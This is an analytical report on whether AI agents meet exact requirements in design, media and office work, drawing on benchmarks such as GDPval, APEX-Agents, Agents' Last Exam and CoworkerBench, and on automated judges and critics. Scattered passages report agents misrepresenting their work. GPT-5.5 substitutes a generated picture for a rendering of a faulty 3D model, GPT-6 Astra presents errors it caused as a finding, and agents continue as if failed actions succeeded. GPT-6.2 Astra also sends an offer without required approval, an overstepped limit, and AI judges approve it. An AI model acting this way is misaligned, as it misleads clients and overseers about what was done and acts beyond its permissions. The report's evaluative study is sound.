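GPT-Image-2 was the fastest of the ten systems and scored highest for visual quality, but it missed nearly half of the dependent changes. A client who only glanced at the new dashboard might well accept it despite the errors. The 91.6% for preserved content is the share of individual checks passed, so the share of pictures with no unwanted change could be considerably lower.

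Newer generators may be better at editing images. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) says the new model is better at changing only what the user asks for and at keeping earlier edits intact. It includes a customer's praise but no test results.

Masking lets a user change part of an audio recording and keep the rest. The user marks a section, and the software regenerates only that section. Evans and colleagues use masking to replace one or more sections of a recording or to continue it past its end. It works well for replacing a bad half-second, but the mask selects a stretch of time, so the user can't replace a piano and keep a violin that is playing at the same moment.

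Games need another kind of controlled change, because a single footstep sound becomes irritating when repeated. A designer needs many versions that all sound like the same boot, so a sound effect is a one-shot task only when the client needs just one. *A Production-Oriented Framework for Evaluation of SFX Generation* (Desbos, Bahram and colleagues, 2026) compared five sound models on this task, with ten variations of each of 400 recordings. Typical faults included near-duplicates and sounds that no longer resembled the original. AudioX had the best overall balance, while other models were better for particular edits. The study doesn't compare the models with sound designers.

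### The same character from shot to shot

Long videos usually consist of many short clips. An eight-minute film made from eight-second clips needs 60 of them, and each new clip is another chance for a character's face or coat to change.

*EntityBench* (2026) compares video systems with each other on this, using 140 episodes (2,491 shots) based on real films and other stories. A character or object may disappear for as many as 48 shots before it returns. With existing methods, consistency fell sharply as the gap grew. A system that stored checked reference pictures of each character, object and place before generating any video kept characters much more consistent.

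*PersonaShot* (2026) covers about 1,000 sequences and examines whether characters' physical and emotional states carry over between shots, as well as their appearance. Even attractive videos often reset a character's physical state at a cut, so wet hair, for example, might be dry in the next shot. This study also compares models only with each other.

Both results fit the idea that generators do well on single outputs partly because a single output requires no memory of earlier ones. Five views of one building do require it, because a builder can't use the set if a window moves slightly from one picture to the next.

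### Specified notes and instruments

One project in the Remote Labor Index is a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The freelancer reported 30 hours of work, according to Brand and Burnham. A generator could produce a pleasant version of the song in seconds, but the client specified the tune and the instruments, and musicians need written parts to perform it.

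Current music generators don't follow instructions about rhythm and tempo dependably. *TMD-Bench* (2026) used AI software to compare generated music with the request. The best model for rhythm scored only 0.59 out of 1, and it scored 0.51 for tempo. Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring software. The benchmark compares generators with each other, not with musicians.

Generated music can also match a request by coincidence. If a generator writes most of its music with four beats to the bar, it will usually satisfy a request for four beats even if the request has no effect. *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (2026) therefore examines how much more often a key or beat pattern occurs when the prompt specifies it.

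Written music is easier to control, because the tempo is a number in the file. *Text2Score* (2026) describes a system that produces editable sheet music from a prompt. About 97% of its files were valid, and 92% of its scores had the requested tempo. It also did well on tests of whether instruments could play their parts. These tests compare it with other AI systems, and a playable part can still be dull, so they don't show that it could replace an arranger.

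### Files that other people can edit

A designer's source file contains more than the finished picture. It may keep the background, the photograph and the headline on separate layers, so a colleague can correct a date without changing anything else. A vector file stores shapes as lines and curves, which a printer can enlarge to any size. A computer-aided design (CAD) file stores the geometry and dimensions a manufacturer needs to make an object.

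An ordinary image generator produces none of this. Software can try to recover the structure from a flat picture, but it's difficult. Deganutti and colleagues asked four models to list the parts of a design from back to front. The best model put about 57% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about half for guessing. The researchers also describe writing accurate vector code as "largely unsolved" for the leading models of early 2026.

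A model can edit a picture much faster and with fewer unwanted changes when it has the source file. Guo and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-Flash the original code for 316 of their pictures. It preserved 95.9% of the content that should not change, up from 84.2% when it had only the picture, and took 87 seconds instead of 366. A client who receives only a flat picture faces similar delays and unwanted changes with each later edit.

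In CAD and 3D work, a picture can look good even when the 3D model behind it is bad, as happened in GPT-5.5's bathroom project. That is one case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Is the generator or the agent at fault?

An agent that uses an image generator can fail because the generator can't draw what the agent needs, or because the agent doesn't ask for the right thing. Guo and colleagues separated these causes by giving GPT-Image-2 a list of every change that each edit required. Across 316 tasks, the model made 86.8% of the changes that followed from the requested edit, up from 55.1% without the list. About 70% of the changes it missed without the list were therefore due to failing to work out what else had to change, and most of the rest were probably drawing errors.

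When DeepSeek-Flash wrote code for the same edits, it also improved with that list, from 65.2% to 88.6%. Language models evidently have trouble spotting consequences too, so having an agent write the list before calling the generator helps less than one might hope.

The scaffold a model runs in also affects how many edits it finishes in time. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, finished 65.6% of the edits within 30 minutes in Codex but less than 5% in Claude Code, where it spent too long analysing before it drew anything.

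Whether characters stay consistent across a video depends partly on how the agent manages the generator's reference pictures. *GroundShot* (2026) describes an agent system that manages these pictures without changing the video generator. The system can generate a later scene first if that scene shows a character more clearly, because a poor early picture would be a weak reference for every shot that follows.

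Garbled lettering is more clearly the generator's fault. Brand and Burnham point out that agents in an early Remote Labor Index set-up relied on Google's Veo for video, so their work had Veo's problems with text. A better prompt might not fix that, but an agent could generate the video without text and add the words in an editing program.

### One logo, then a brand package

Suppose a new café called Heron wants a logo with a heron standing in a coffee cup and the name underneath, in dark green. An image generator can make this in one attempt. The name has only five letters, many different herons would be acceptable, and the owner can judge the result at a glance. The image is enough if the café only needs a picture for its social media page.

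Next, the owner asks for one exact green, #1E4D3B. The generated picture probably contains many slightly different greens, because the generator has no single setting for the bird's colour. Strictly speaking, one attempt was not enough, but a short program can easily replace all those greens with the right one.

Then a sign-maker asks for a vector file. Even a perfect generated picture isn't enough here, because it is the wrong kind of file. Tracing software can turn the picture's outlines into curves, though some may be bumpy and need redrawing. A language model could write the vector code directly, but it would have to draw the heron itself, which models did poorly in early 2026.

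The next step is to make mock-ups of the logo on a cup, a paper bag and the shopfront. A generator can make attractive ones from a reference picture, but it may change the beak or the lettering. It would be safer to generate a blank cup and have a program place the real logo on it.

The last addition is a style guide, which lists the colours and typefaces and shows how much space to leave around the logo. The files now depend on each other. If the owner chooses a slightly lighter green, the vector files, the mock-ups and the colour code in the guide must all change.

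The package is much easier to produce if the agent makes one master vector file and creates everything else from it. A program can then easily do most of the later steps, and a change of colour takes only one edit and a re-export. An agent that generates each item separately may deliver a dozen attractive pictures of slightly different herons, and the owner might not notice until the sign arrives and doesn't match the cups.

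## How well do agents meet a brief with many exact requirements?

An agent can meet nearly every requirement in a brief and still deliver work that the client can't use. Suppose a brief has 20 requirements that must all hold, and an agent meets each one independently 95% of the time. The chance that it meets all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same formula applies to a chain of steps, but the requirements don't have to be met in order, so even a single poster with 20 required details can fail this way.

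To complete 90% of jobs with 20 requirements, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time. The client's tolerance matters almost as much as the agent's accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy per requirement misses at most one of the 20 about 74% of the time, so a client who can accept one miss would accept about twice as many jobs as a client who insists on all 20. Whether a miss is acceptable depends on the requirement, since a restaurant might overlook a slightly wrong red on its menu but not a wrong price.

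How the misses are spread across jobs also matters, as it does for errors in a long run. Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs with 20 requirements per job. The first misses every requirement in five jobs and none in the other 95, while the second misses exactly one requirement in every job. Both meet 95% of the requirements, but a client who needs every requirement met could use 95 of the first agent's deliverables and none of the second's.

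Several benchmarks therefore report two numbers. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents for professional work, lists both a rubric average and a rate of perfect completion for Odysseys, a set of long web and file tasks. Other benchmarks in the survey report a pass rate and a partial score. A score of 70% could mean that an agent earned 70% of the available credit on average, or that it completed 70% of the tasks perfectly.

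### Requirements that the brief leaves out

Clients also have requirements they never write down. Suppose a company orders a chart for its annual report. The brief says the chart must cover 2019 to 2025, be 1,200 pixels wide and carry a particular title. The company attaches last year's report, in which its own figures are always blue, its competitors' are grey, and each chart makes a single point. A good designer would follow that house style even though nobody listed its rules. The company may also plan to print the report in black and white, and might mention this only if asked.

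A short program can check the width of the chart. House style is harder, because the agent has to work out which features of the examples are rules and which are coincidences. Ten old charts might all use blue for the company and have five bars, but only the blue is a rule. The supplied files don't show that the chart will be printed in black and white, so the agent has to ask or guess correctly.

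An implied requirement can be much easier to meet when it is written down. In the picture-editing tests by Guo and colleagues, for example, GPT-Image-2 missed far fewer dependent changes when it had a list of them.

Like the Remote Labor Index, the two large office benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents, do not let the agent talk to the client, as Brand and Burnham point out. Their scores measure how well agents meet stated requirements and some implied ones, but not whether they ask good questions.

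### Many instructions at once, or a few at a time

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested how the number of instructions alone affects whether models follow them. It asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list, which grew to as many as 500 words. Each instruction was easy on its own, and a program could check whether the word appeared.

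The best model included 68% of the required words when the list had 500. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect on lists of about 100 words but declined on longer ones, while weaker models lost accuracy on much shorter lists. Models also tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. When they made errors, they mostly left words out, though they sometimes used a related form, such as "accountable" instead of "accountability".

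The result for 500 requirements makes models look worse than they would on an ordinary brief, because few clients send that many. But the test was too easy in another way, because the words on its list don't conflict with each other as the requirements for a floor plan do. For example, moving a wall to fit a wider bath can make the bedroom too small for the bed.

Spreading requirements over several messages can also reduce performance. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, database queries and summaries, and had a simulated user reveal them piece by piece. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the complete instructions in one message.

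When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the splitting itself was not the cause. In the conversations, models often produced a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and kept building on them after the user had supplied the real information.

When requirements were revealed gradually, the models' best runs got only moderately worse, but the gap between their good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. Reliability therefore fell much more than ability. An easy remedy may be for clients to collect everything they have said so far into one complete brief and start a new conversation.

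The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the 68% and 39% figures don't describe the agents of late 2026. The effects may have shrunk or disappeared in the strongest models. ORGWorld, which tested 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays, provides some current evidence on changing requirements. Agents had to handle responsibilities that changed during the day and keep following the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the other 16 completed less than 20%.

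Even the best model in that test failed about three workdays in ten. The completion rate alone isn't enough to tell how many of those failures came from changing requirements and how many from ordinary mistakes. To find out, researchers would need a control like the one Laban and colleagues used, in which the same agents do the same work with everything specified at the start.

### GDPval and APEX-Agents

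Office work is a good test of how exact requirements affect agents, because it avoids most of the difficulties of 3D and video. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, with 30 expert-written tasks for each occupation. In one task, the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and must prepare a quote for a prospective customer. It gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and the quote must follow World Health Organization standards that the agent has to find on the web. In another, the agent acts as a supervisor at a private investigation firm and must combine two field investigators' reports into one report on an insurance claim.

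APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professional experts. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created its 480 tasks, which are set in 33 simulated workplaces, or "worlds", each with its own files and applications (*APEX-Agents*, 2026). One task is to value the payments that shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. The agent has a spreadsheet and the company's documents, but the file system also holds documents about unrelated companies and projects.

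Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks in February 2026:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 480, all public |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Web access | Yes | No |
| Usual output | Office files | A text answer in about 90% of tasks |
| Judge | Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the work against a rubric |
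| Top score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The top score was much lower on the shorter tasks, which took people less than a third as long. This is some evidence against the view that short tasks are easy, but it doesn't show that agents do better on long ones, because the two percentages measure different things.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval means that experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%. If two professionals did every task equally well and the experts never called a tie, each would win about half the time, so a score of 50% on GDPval is close to human level. On APEX-Agents, a score of 50% would mean that the agent failed half the tasks.

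An agent can also win a comparison despite missing a requirement. If its quote leaves out a delivery date but the human's has a worse fault, an expert may reasonably prefer the agent's, although a real customer would send either back. Under a rubric that requires the date, the agent's quote would fail that item. Appearance may also have swayed the experts. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI says little about how it got them to think like paying customers.

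An agent can get most details right and still have a low pass rate on APEX-Agents. If a task depends on five separate facts and the agent gets each one right 79% of the time, it would get all five right about 30% of the time. A specialist might find its answers mostly sensible but be unable to send them to a client.

The two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length or requirements. APEX-Agents used AI models to make its tasks harder, while GDPval had at least a basic filter to exclude trivial ones. Revising tasks until models struggle leads to low scores at first, however long the tasks take.

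The clutter in APEX-Agents probably made agents perform worse. An agent that takes one figure from the wrong company's folder can do every later calculation correctly and still produce a worthless valuation. GDPval tasks have no wrong folders to open. Clutter adds an unstated requirement to use only the right sources in every task. This may be one of the more realistic parts of APEX-Agents, but Brand and Burnham could not judge how closely the invented clutter resembles that of a real office.

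Finally, the scaffold may have held agents back. The original APEX-Agents set-up offered 79 tools, and the agent had to choose which ones to keep in its context. Many only repackaged common Python programs for editing documents and slides. Brand and Burnham suspected that models would do better with a plain coding scaffold such as Claude Code.

### Newer office scores

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen sharply since February. By late September 2026, the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, each with a margin of error of just under five points. Sonnet's lead over Opus is well within those margins.

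If a task succeeds only when the agent gets five independent facts right, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 75.5% means that the share of facts it gets wrong falls from about 21% to 5.5%.

However, Mercor revised the benchmark in between, and its page now links to version 1.1 of the data. Part of the 45-point rise could come from changes to the tasks, grading or tools rather than from better models. Running Opus 4.6 on the new version would show how much the revision contributed.

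Another reason for caution is that the tasks are public, so developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident. Mercor added tasks written by its own experts to BrowseComp, a public test in which agents search the web for obscure information. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original and 60.5% on the extended version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol dropped from 89.4% to 63.2%. The new questions may be harder, but familiarity with the old ones could also explain some of the difference. Familiarity may also have raised scores on APEX-Agents.

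Results differ between kinds of office work too. On Mercor's accounting tasks, which also require several applications, Opus 5.5 had the top score, 61.8%. It scored about 12 points higher in banking, consulting and law.

GDPval has become less useful for tracking the newest models. In February, it was already closer to its ceiling than the other two economic benchmarks. OpenAI reported no GDPval result when it released GPT-6 Astra in October, according to another EconoTimes article (2026), so that model has no official score to compare with February's 74%.

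The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the public tasks. An AI model compares the outputs of two other models without seeing the professional's work, so the results can rank models but don't show how often any of them matches a professional. The rankings also depend on the AI judge's accuracy, and the Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts less often than experts agree with each other.

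### Agents' Last Exam

GDPval relies on expert preference, and APEX-Agents mostly requires text. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests exact requirements more directly, across a much wider range of software. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, built with more than 250 industry experts. Experts uploaded their own past projects, which had taken days or weeks of work. The tasks cover most kinds of professional work that people do on a computer, including engineering, media and finance.

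The team wanted complete jobs, so it excluded single edits such as applying a colour filter in the video program DaVinci. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race is suitable because the agent must track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

The result also had to be checkable. The team's example of a suitable task is to reproduce an existing game in the program RPGMaker XP. Software can then play both versions with the same sequence of moves and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the state of each event. "Design an RPG game with monsters" would not qualify, because almost anything could satisfy it.

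This rule removes the freedom that helps image generators. An agent reproducing a game must put each treasure chest in its one correct place, while an agent designing its own game can put it wherever it looks good. A reproduced map with a chest in the next room is wrong even if it is attractive.

For each task, the agent receives a description, input files and a remote computer with the necessary software. It can use graphical programs and the command line, and it saves its work in an output folder. The reference answer is in a separate folder that the agent can't see. A program then uses the expert's reference and rubric to score the output between 0 and 1. The benchmark reports both this partial score and the share of tasks that pass in full.

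In June 2026, the strongest combination of model and scaffold was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. It fully passed fewer than half of the tasks in the benchmark's easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest. The average full pass rate in the hardest tier was below 1% across the mainstream combinations. Yet GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work done through a command line.

Every task has an objective check, so these failures can't be a matter of taste, as some of the rejections in the Remote Labor Index may be. But the tasks combine exact requirements, specialist software and long chains of work, and the low scores don't show which of the three caused the failures. The partial scores could help separate them. Several failed outputs that each score 0.9 would point to a few missed requirements, while several zeros would suggest that the agent never got the software to work.

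A strict check may also reject good work. If a surveyor's drawing differs from the reference by a millimetre, a program with a tight limit would fail it, even though a client would not care. The team tries to prevent this by having experts review whether each limit is too tight or too loose. When the paper came out, 323 of the 1,490 tasks were still waiting for quality control.

The benchmark should be hard to memorise because Sun and colleagues released only 150 tasks and plan to replace them over time. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger models, so the June results are already out of date.

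In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields by contribution to GDP or from an official list of occupations. They argue that a test should concentrate on fields where the best models will matter most, and their own GDPx has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, finance, law and biology. Their objection is fair for someone deciding which expensive model to buy, but less relevant to how agents do on ordinary commissioned work, where a broad sample is an advantage. Even within GDPx, overall rank can mislead, since GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November but Kan and colleagues considered it bad at software engineering.

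### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

All of these benchmarks use tasks that outsiders prepared for a test. In February 2026, Epoch AI began trying something closer to hiring an agent. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents tasks he picked from his own work. The agents failed every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

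The group then expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

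This set-up has more implied requirements than GDPval. A new employee at Epoch receives examples of earlier work and is supposed to notice how the group does things. The rubrics for the models used the same standards that Epoch applies to its staff.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye add that the work on every task would have been rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it.

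The models averaged 65% but produced no acceptable deliverables, so their misses were spread across every job. If they had done about two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest completely, Epoch could have automated two-thirds of the tasks immediately. Instead, someone would have to check and fix each piece of work. The simple formula predicts a similar result. With a rubric of ten independent items and a 65% chance of meeting each, an agent would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

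A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models did well on the easier items. The models could propose promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning one into an experiment that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do, a mistake that would have been easy to miss. A manager would not think to warn against this in a brief, but a competent researcher would know to avoid it.

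The leading models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Mantell and Stewart note that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

### Two charts

Two of Epoch's own tasks are the closest comparison, because both produce a single data visualization. In one, the agent had to make a basic chart. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one in a single try, so Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

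In the other task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch's style. It produced a cluttered graph with too much information to communicate well. An Epoch designer who did the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The chart that failed may have taken more work than the one that passed, but the more likely cause is that its main requirement was implied. The medium and the number of finished files don't explain the difference. Adding a label or data series can help a chart satisfy a written list of contents, and each addition can look sensible by itself. But house style may require the designer to leave most of them out, and the examples show only what designers kept.

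This is one graphic by one model, so it can't show how often agents fail at house style. But it suggests why an office may find that AI can make charts but not in the office's own style. A client who wants charts in that style could try writing it down, with a limit on the number of labels and one sentence stating the point the chart must make. The agent would then have several explicit requirements to meet instead of an implied one, though the design might still not be good.

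Removing the basic chart also affects the average. Epoch takes out tasks that a model can do, so the 65% covers work that models still can't do. The effect is probably small, since including the chart as a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised a simple average to about 68%. But if Epoch removes more tasks as models master them, the average could stay near 65% for years while agents take over much of the work.

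The stronger models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the standard for employees and could not do the group's work unaided. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were the two highest-ranked models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

Models can make a lot of progress even when none of them meets the standard. If an agent's success rate on each item of a ten-item rubric rose from 65% to 95%, the share of tasks it completed would rise from about 1% to about 60%. That would save an office a lot of work, but a manager would still have to check every deliverable to find the four in ten that needed repair.

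## Can agents find and repair their own faults?

A manager could skip much of that checking if agents reliably found and repaired their own faults. Most agents try to. For example, an agent building a web page may open it, see that a button covers the title, move the button and look again. This loop fails if the agent doesn't notice the fault or can't fix it without breaking something else.

### Inspecting code, sound, 3D models and games

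Code is the easiest kind of work for an agent to inspect. An agent can run a test in seconds, and a failed test usually shows which value was wrong and where. The result is text, which a language model can read directly. A test can still miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as an ugly layout.

A sound mix is harder to check. Software can measure its loudness and detect distortion, but someone has to listen to it to notice that a voice-over sounds robotic. An agent whose model can't process sound can check only the measurements.

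To inspect a 3D model, an agent has to choose its own views, rotating the model and zooming in, because a front view can hide a missing back wall. It also needs to know what good work looks like. An agent that doesn't know how a jeweller shapes a prong can approve a bad one even when the fault is visible.

A game has to run before anyone can judge it. For example, a door might fail to open only when the player has already dropped the key, and no single screenshot would show that. Real-time games are especially hard for an agent that works from screenshots, because the enemies keep moving while the model processes the last one.

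In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures on the Remote Labor Index to agents that could not verify their work and fix mistakes. The problem was worst in architecture, game development and web development, where checking the work means looking at it and interacting with it. They based this explanation on the judges' comments, not on an experiment. Some of those agents might have found every fault and still been unable to produce a better design.

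### Adding a critic

The Center for AI Safety added a critic to its July 2026 runs to inspect the work as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the deliverable with the brief. The worker then revises, and this repeats until the critic accepts the work or the project's AI budget runs out. The Center has published no score without the critic, so the size of its effect is unknown.

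How much a critic helps also depends on how well the worker can repair faults. Suppose 60 of 100 deliverables are faulty. A critic that catches 70% of the faulty ones sends back 42. If the worker can repair half of those, the number of acceptable deliverables rises from 40 to 61. A perfect critic would raise it only to 70, because the worker still could not repair the other half. False alarms reduce the gain, since a worker may spoil good work while trying to fix a fault that isn't there.

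A separate critic may help partly because models treat their own text differently from text from other sources. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) describes an experiment with school-style maths problems that contained a wrong claim. The model rarely pointed out the error when the claim appeared as its own earlier reasoning, but often did when the same words appeared as a user message, tool output or a stored memory.

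However, changing the label did not make the final answers more accurate. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so the new label mainly made them report errors more openly. That is still useful in a project, where someone can act on a reported fault. But the result suggests that presenting a deliverable as another agent's work won't be enough to improve it.

Finding a fault and repairing it also seem to be separate skills. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) examined systems in which one model does a task, another reviews the work, and the work then goes back for revision. The reviewer's ability affected which work it rejected, but not how well the system repaired that work. In mathematics, *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) found that precise criticism doesn't guarantee that other agents will use it.

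Agents sometimes fail to recover from a fault even after an explicit error message. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave a range of agents 507 business tasks, including changing bookings, processing refunds and updating insurance claims. On average, the most prominent fault in about 80% of the failed runs involved tools, with the agent not recovering from an error message, an unmet condition or a search that found nothing. Some agents carried on as if the failed action had worked.

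The figure was 96% for Claude Opus 5, which also had the highest success rate. Its figure was high because it had mostly stopped making other kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting to update a record at all, not because it handled tools worse than the others.

### The current state of computer use

A critic has to open a design to inspect it, so checking design work often depends on computer use. Agents are now very good at using computers for short tasks. OSWorld-Verified consists of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing spreadsheets and changing settings. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best complete system at 90.2%, compared with a human success rate of 72.4% reported by gentic.news.

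An average task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) takes agents more than 250 steps, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version, and most tasks require information from two or more applications. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, which counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, listed the same model at 41.7% in September, so it left at least one thing wrong or unfinished in more than half the tasks.

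Small score differences between models on this test mean little because companies run it differently. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a subset of tasks that need no internet connection, while Anthropic's 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five runs graded by another Claude model.

Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of realistic delays, down from about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored lower. That is fast enough for an overnight job, but a critic that has to inspect ten versions of an animation could take much of a day at 40 minutes each.

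Agents that do well on one operating system do not always do well on another. *OS-Omni* (2026) tested agents on 300 long tasks across desktops, phones and websites. All three leading models did better than people on Linux, but the best results were 25.6 percentage points below people's on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. The Center's test desktop runs Linux, so this gap can't explain why agents fail its freelance projects, but it suggests that the same agents might do worse on a designer's Mac.

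In one *OS-Omni* task, an agent sent the same bank transfer twice. In another, it made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left out another. Each click could have worked as intended. The agent could have caught both mistakes by opening the list of transactions or bookings at the end and comparing it with the request, which is much easier than judging a 3D model.

These tests mainly measure whether an agent can operate programs and produce the right files and settings. An agent could score very well on them without being able to tell a professional ring from an amateurish one.

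### An automated judge for freelance projects

The Center also tried to replace its human judges with an agent. The agent opened the worker's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the worker's version.

The Center first calibrated the judge on four earlier systems: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. It chose a single cut-off at which the judge accepted about 3% of their work, close to the 3.3% that human judges accepted. It then used the same cut-off on two newer models that it had not used in the calibration.

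| Worker | Human judges accepted | Automated judge accepted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. It is therefore useful for checking whether a new model is better than an old one, but its estimate of how many projects a client would accept was two or three times too high. Other reasonable cut-offs gave similar overestimates.

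The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables and people accepted 15, so the judge must have accepted at least 28 that a client would reject, or at least 12% of the unacceptable ones. For the earlier systems, it accepted at most about 3% of the unacceptable deliverables. The bad work probably became harder to recognise, since the judge didn't get worse.

The clearest example is GPT-5.5's bathroom project, in which a picture from an image generator replaced one made from the project's malformed 3D model. A designer would normally build the room in 3D and have software calculate each picture from that model, which is called rendering. The picture then matches the model's shapes, sizes and positions.

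A judge who looked only at the picture would see a good bathroom. To discover that the picture is fake, the judge has to open the 3D file, find roughly the same viewpoint and notice that the file doesn't contain the room in the picture. The Center argues that an AI judge often won't do this because it has the same trouble with 3D software as the worker it is judging. The critic has the same trouble. GPT-5.5 worked with a critic in these runs, so either the critic missed the fake or the budget ran out before the worker replaced it.

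### Judges that make the same mistakes as workers

A judge can also share a worker's bad judgement, even when both can open every file. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in 100 simulated workdays with colleagues played by other AI models. In one, the agent is a television programming director who has to move a local show. Under the advertiser's contract, which the agent can read, it may not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra passed this workday in one of three attempts. In the other two, it emailed the offer without approval.

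Five leading models then read the records of 446 workdays, including these, and judged whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. All five approved both of GPT-6.2 Astra's failed days every time they read them, so as critics they would not have sent either day back for repair. Many of their explanations described the offer and called it acceptable. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that "the slot is hers to schedule".

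Of the faults the judge missed across the study, it never mentioned 47%. For another 39%, it described exactly what the agent had done but called it correct. It recognised the remaining 14% as problems but let them pass.

An AI judge with a written list of checks did far better. Barres and colleagues used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, partly because it is cheap, to decide whether the agent had passed each check. The judge's overall verdict matched that of two human reviewers on 142 of 150 workdays. On the other eight, it passed a run that the reviewers had failed.

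The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judges without a list, because the list defines what counts as a failure. A sensible manager might not mind some of the lapses. But people other than the researchers rated about nine in ten of the checks as fair. A company that uses a critic may be able to improve it more cheaply by writing down what the critic must check than by buying a stronger model. Such a list is easiest to write for faults that someone can foresee, such as an offer without approval, and a complete one would be hard to write for a logo.

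### Small faults in long records

A judge may also overlook a fault because the evidence is buried in hundreds of steps. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 166 hours of recordings of people using computers. These people wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded a successful attempt at each. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, so each recording showed competent work that did not meet the request.

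One instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording drew a pentagon. The person then recoloured and exported the logo correctly, and the result looked fine. To reject it, a judge had to spot where the wrong shape appeared in a 115-step recording or carefully compare the final shape with the instruction.

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, was the best judge on the harder half of the benchmark. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings and accepted 71.8% of the valid ones, for an average of 80.9%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 used tools to search the recording, and its average was lower, at 68.6%, when it received everything at once. But Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with tools, scoring 70.4% instead of 77.6%.

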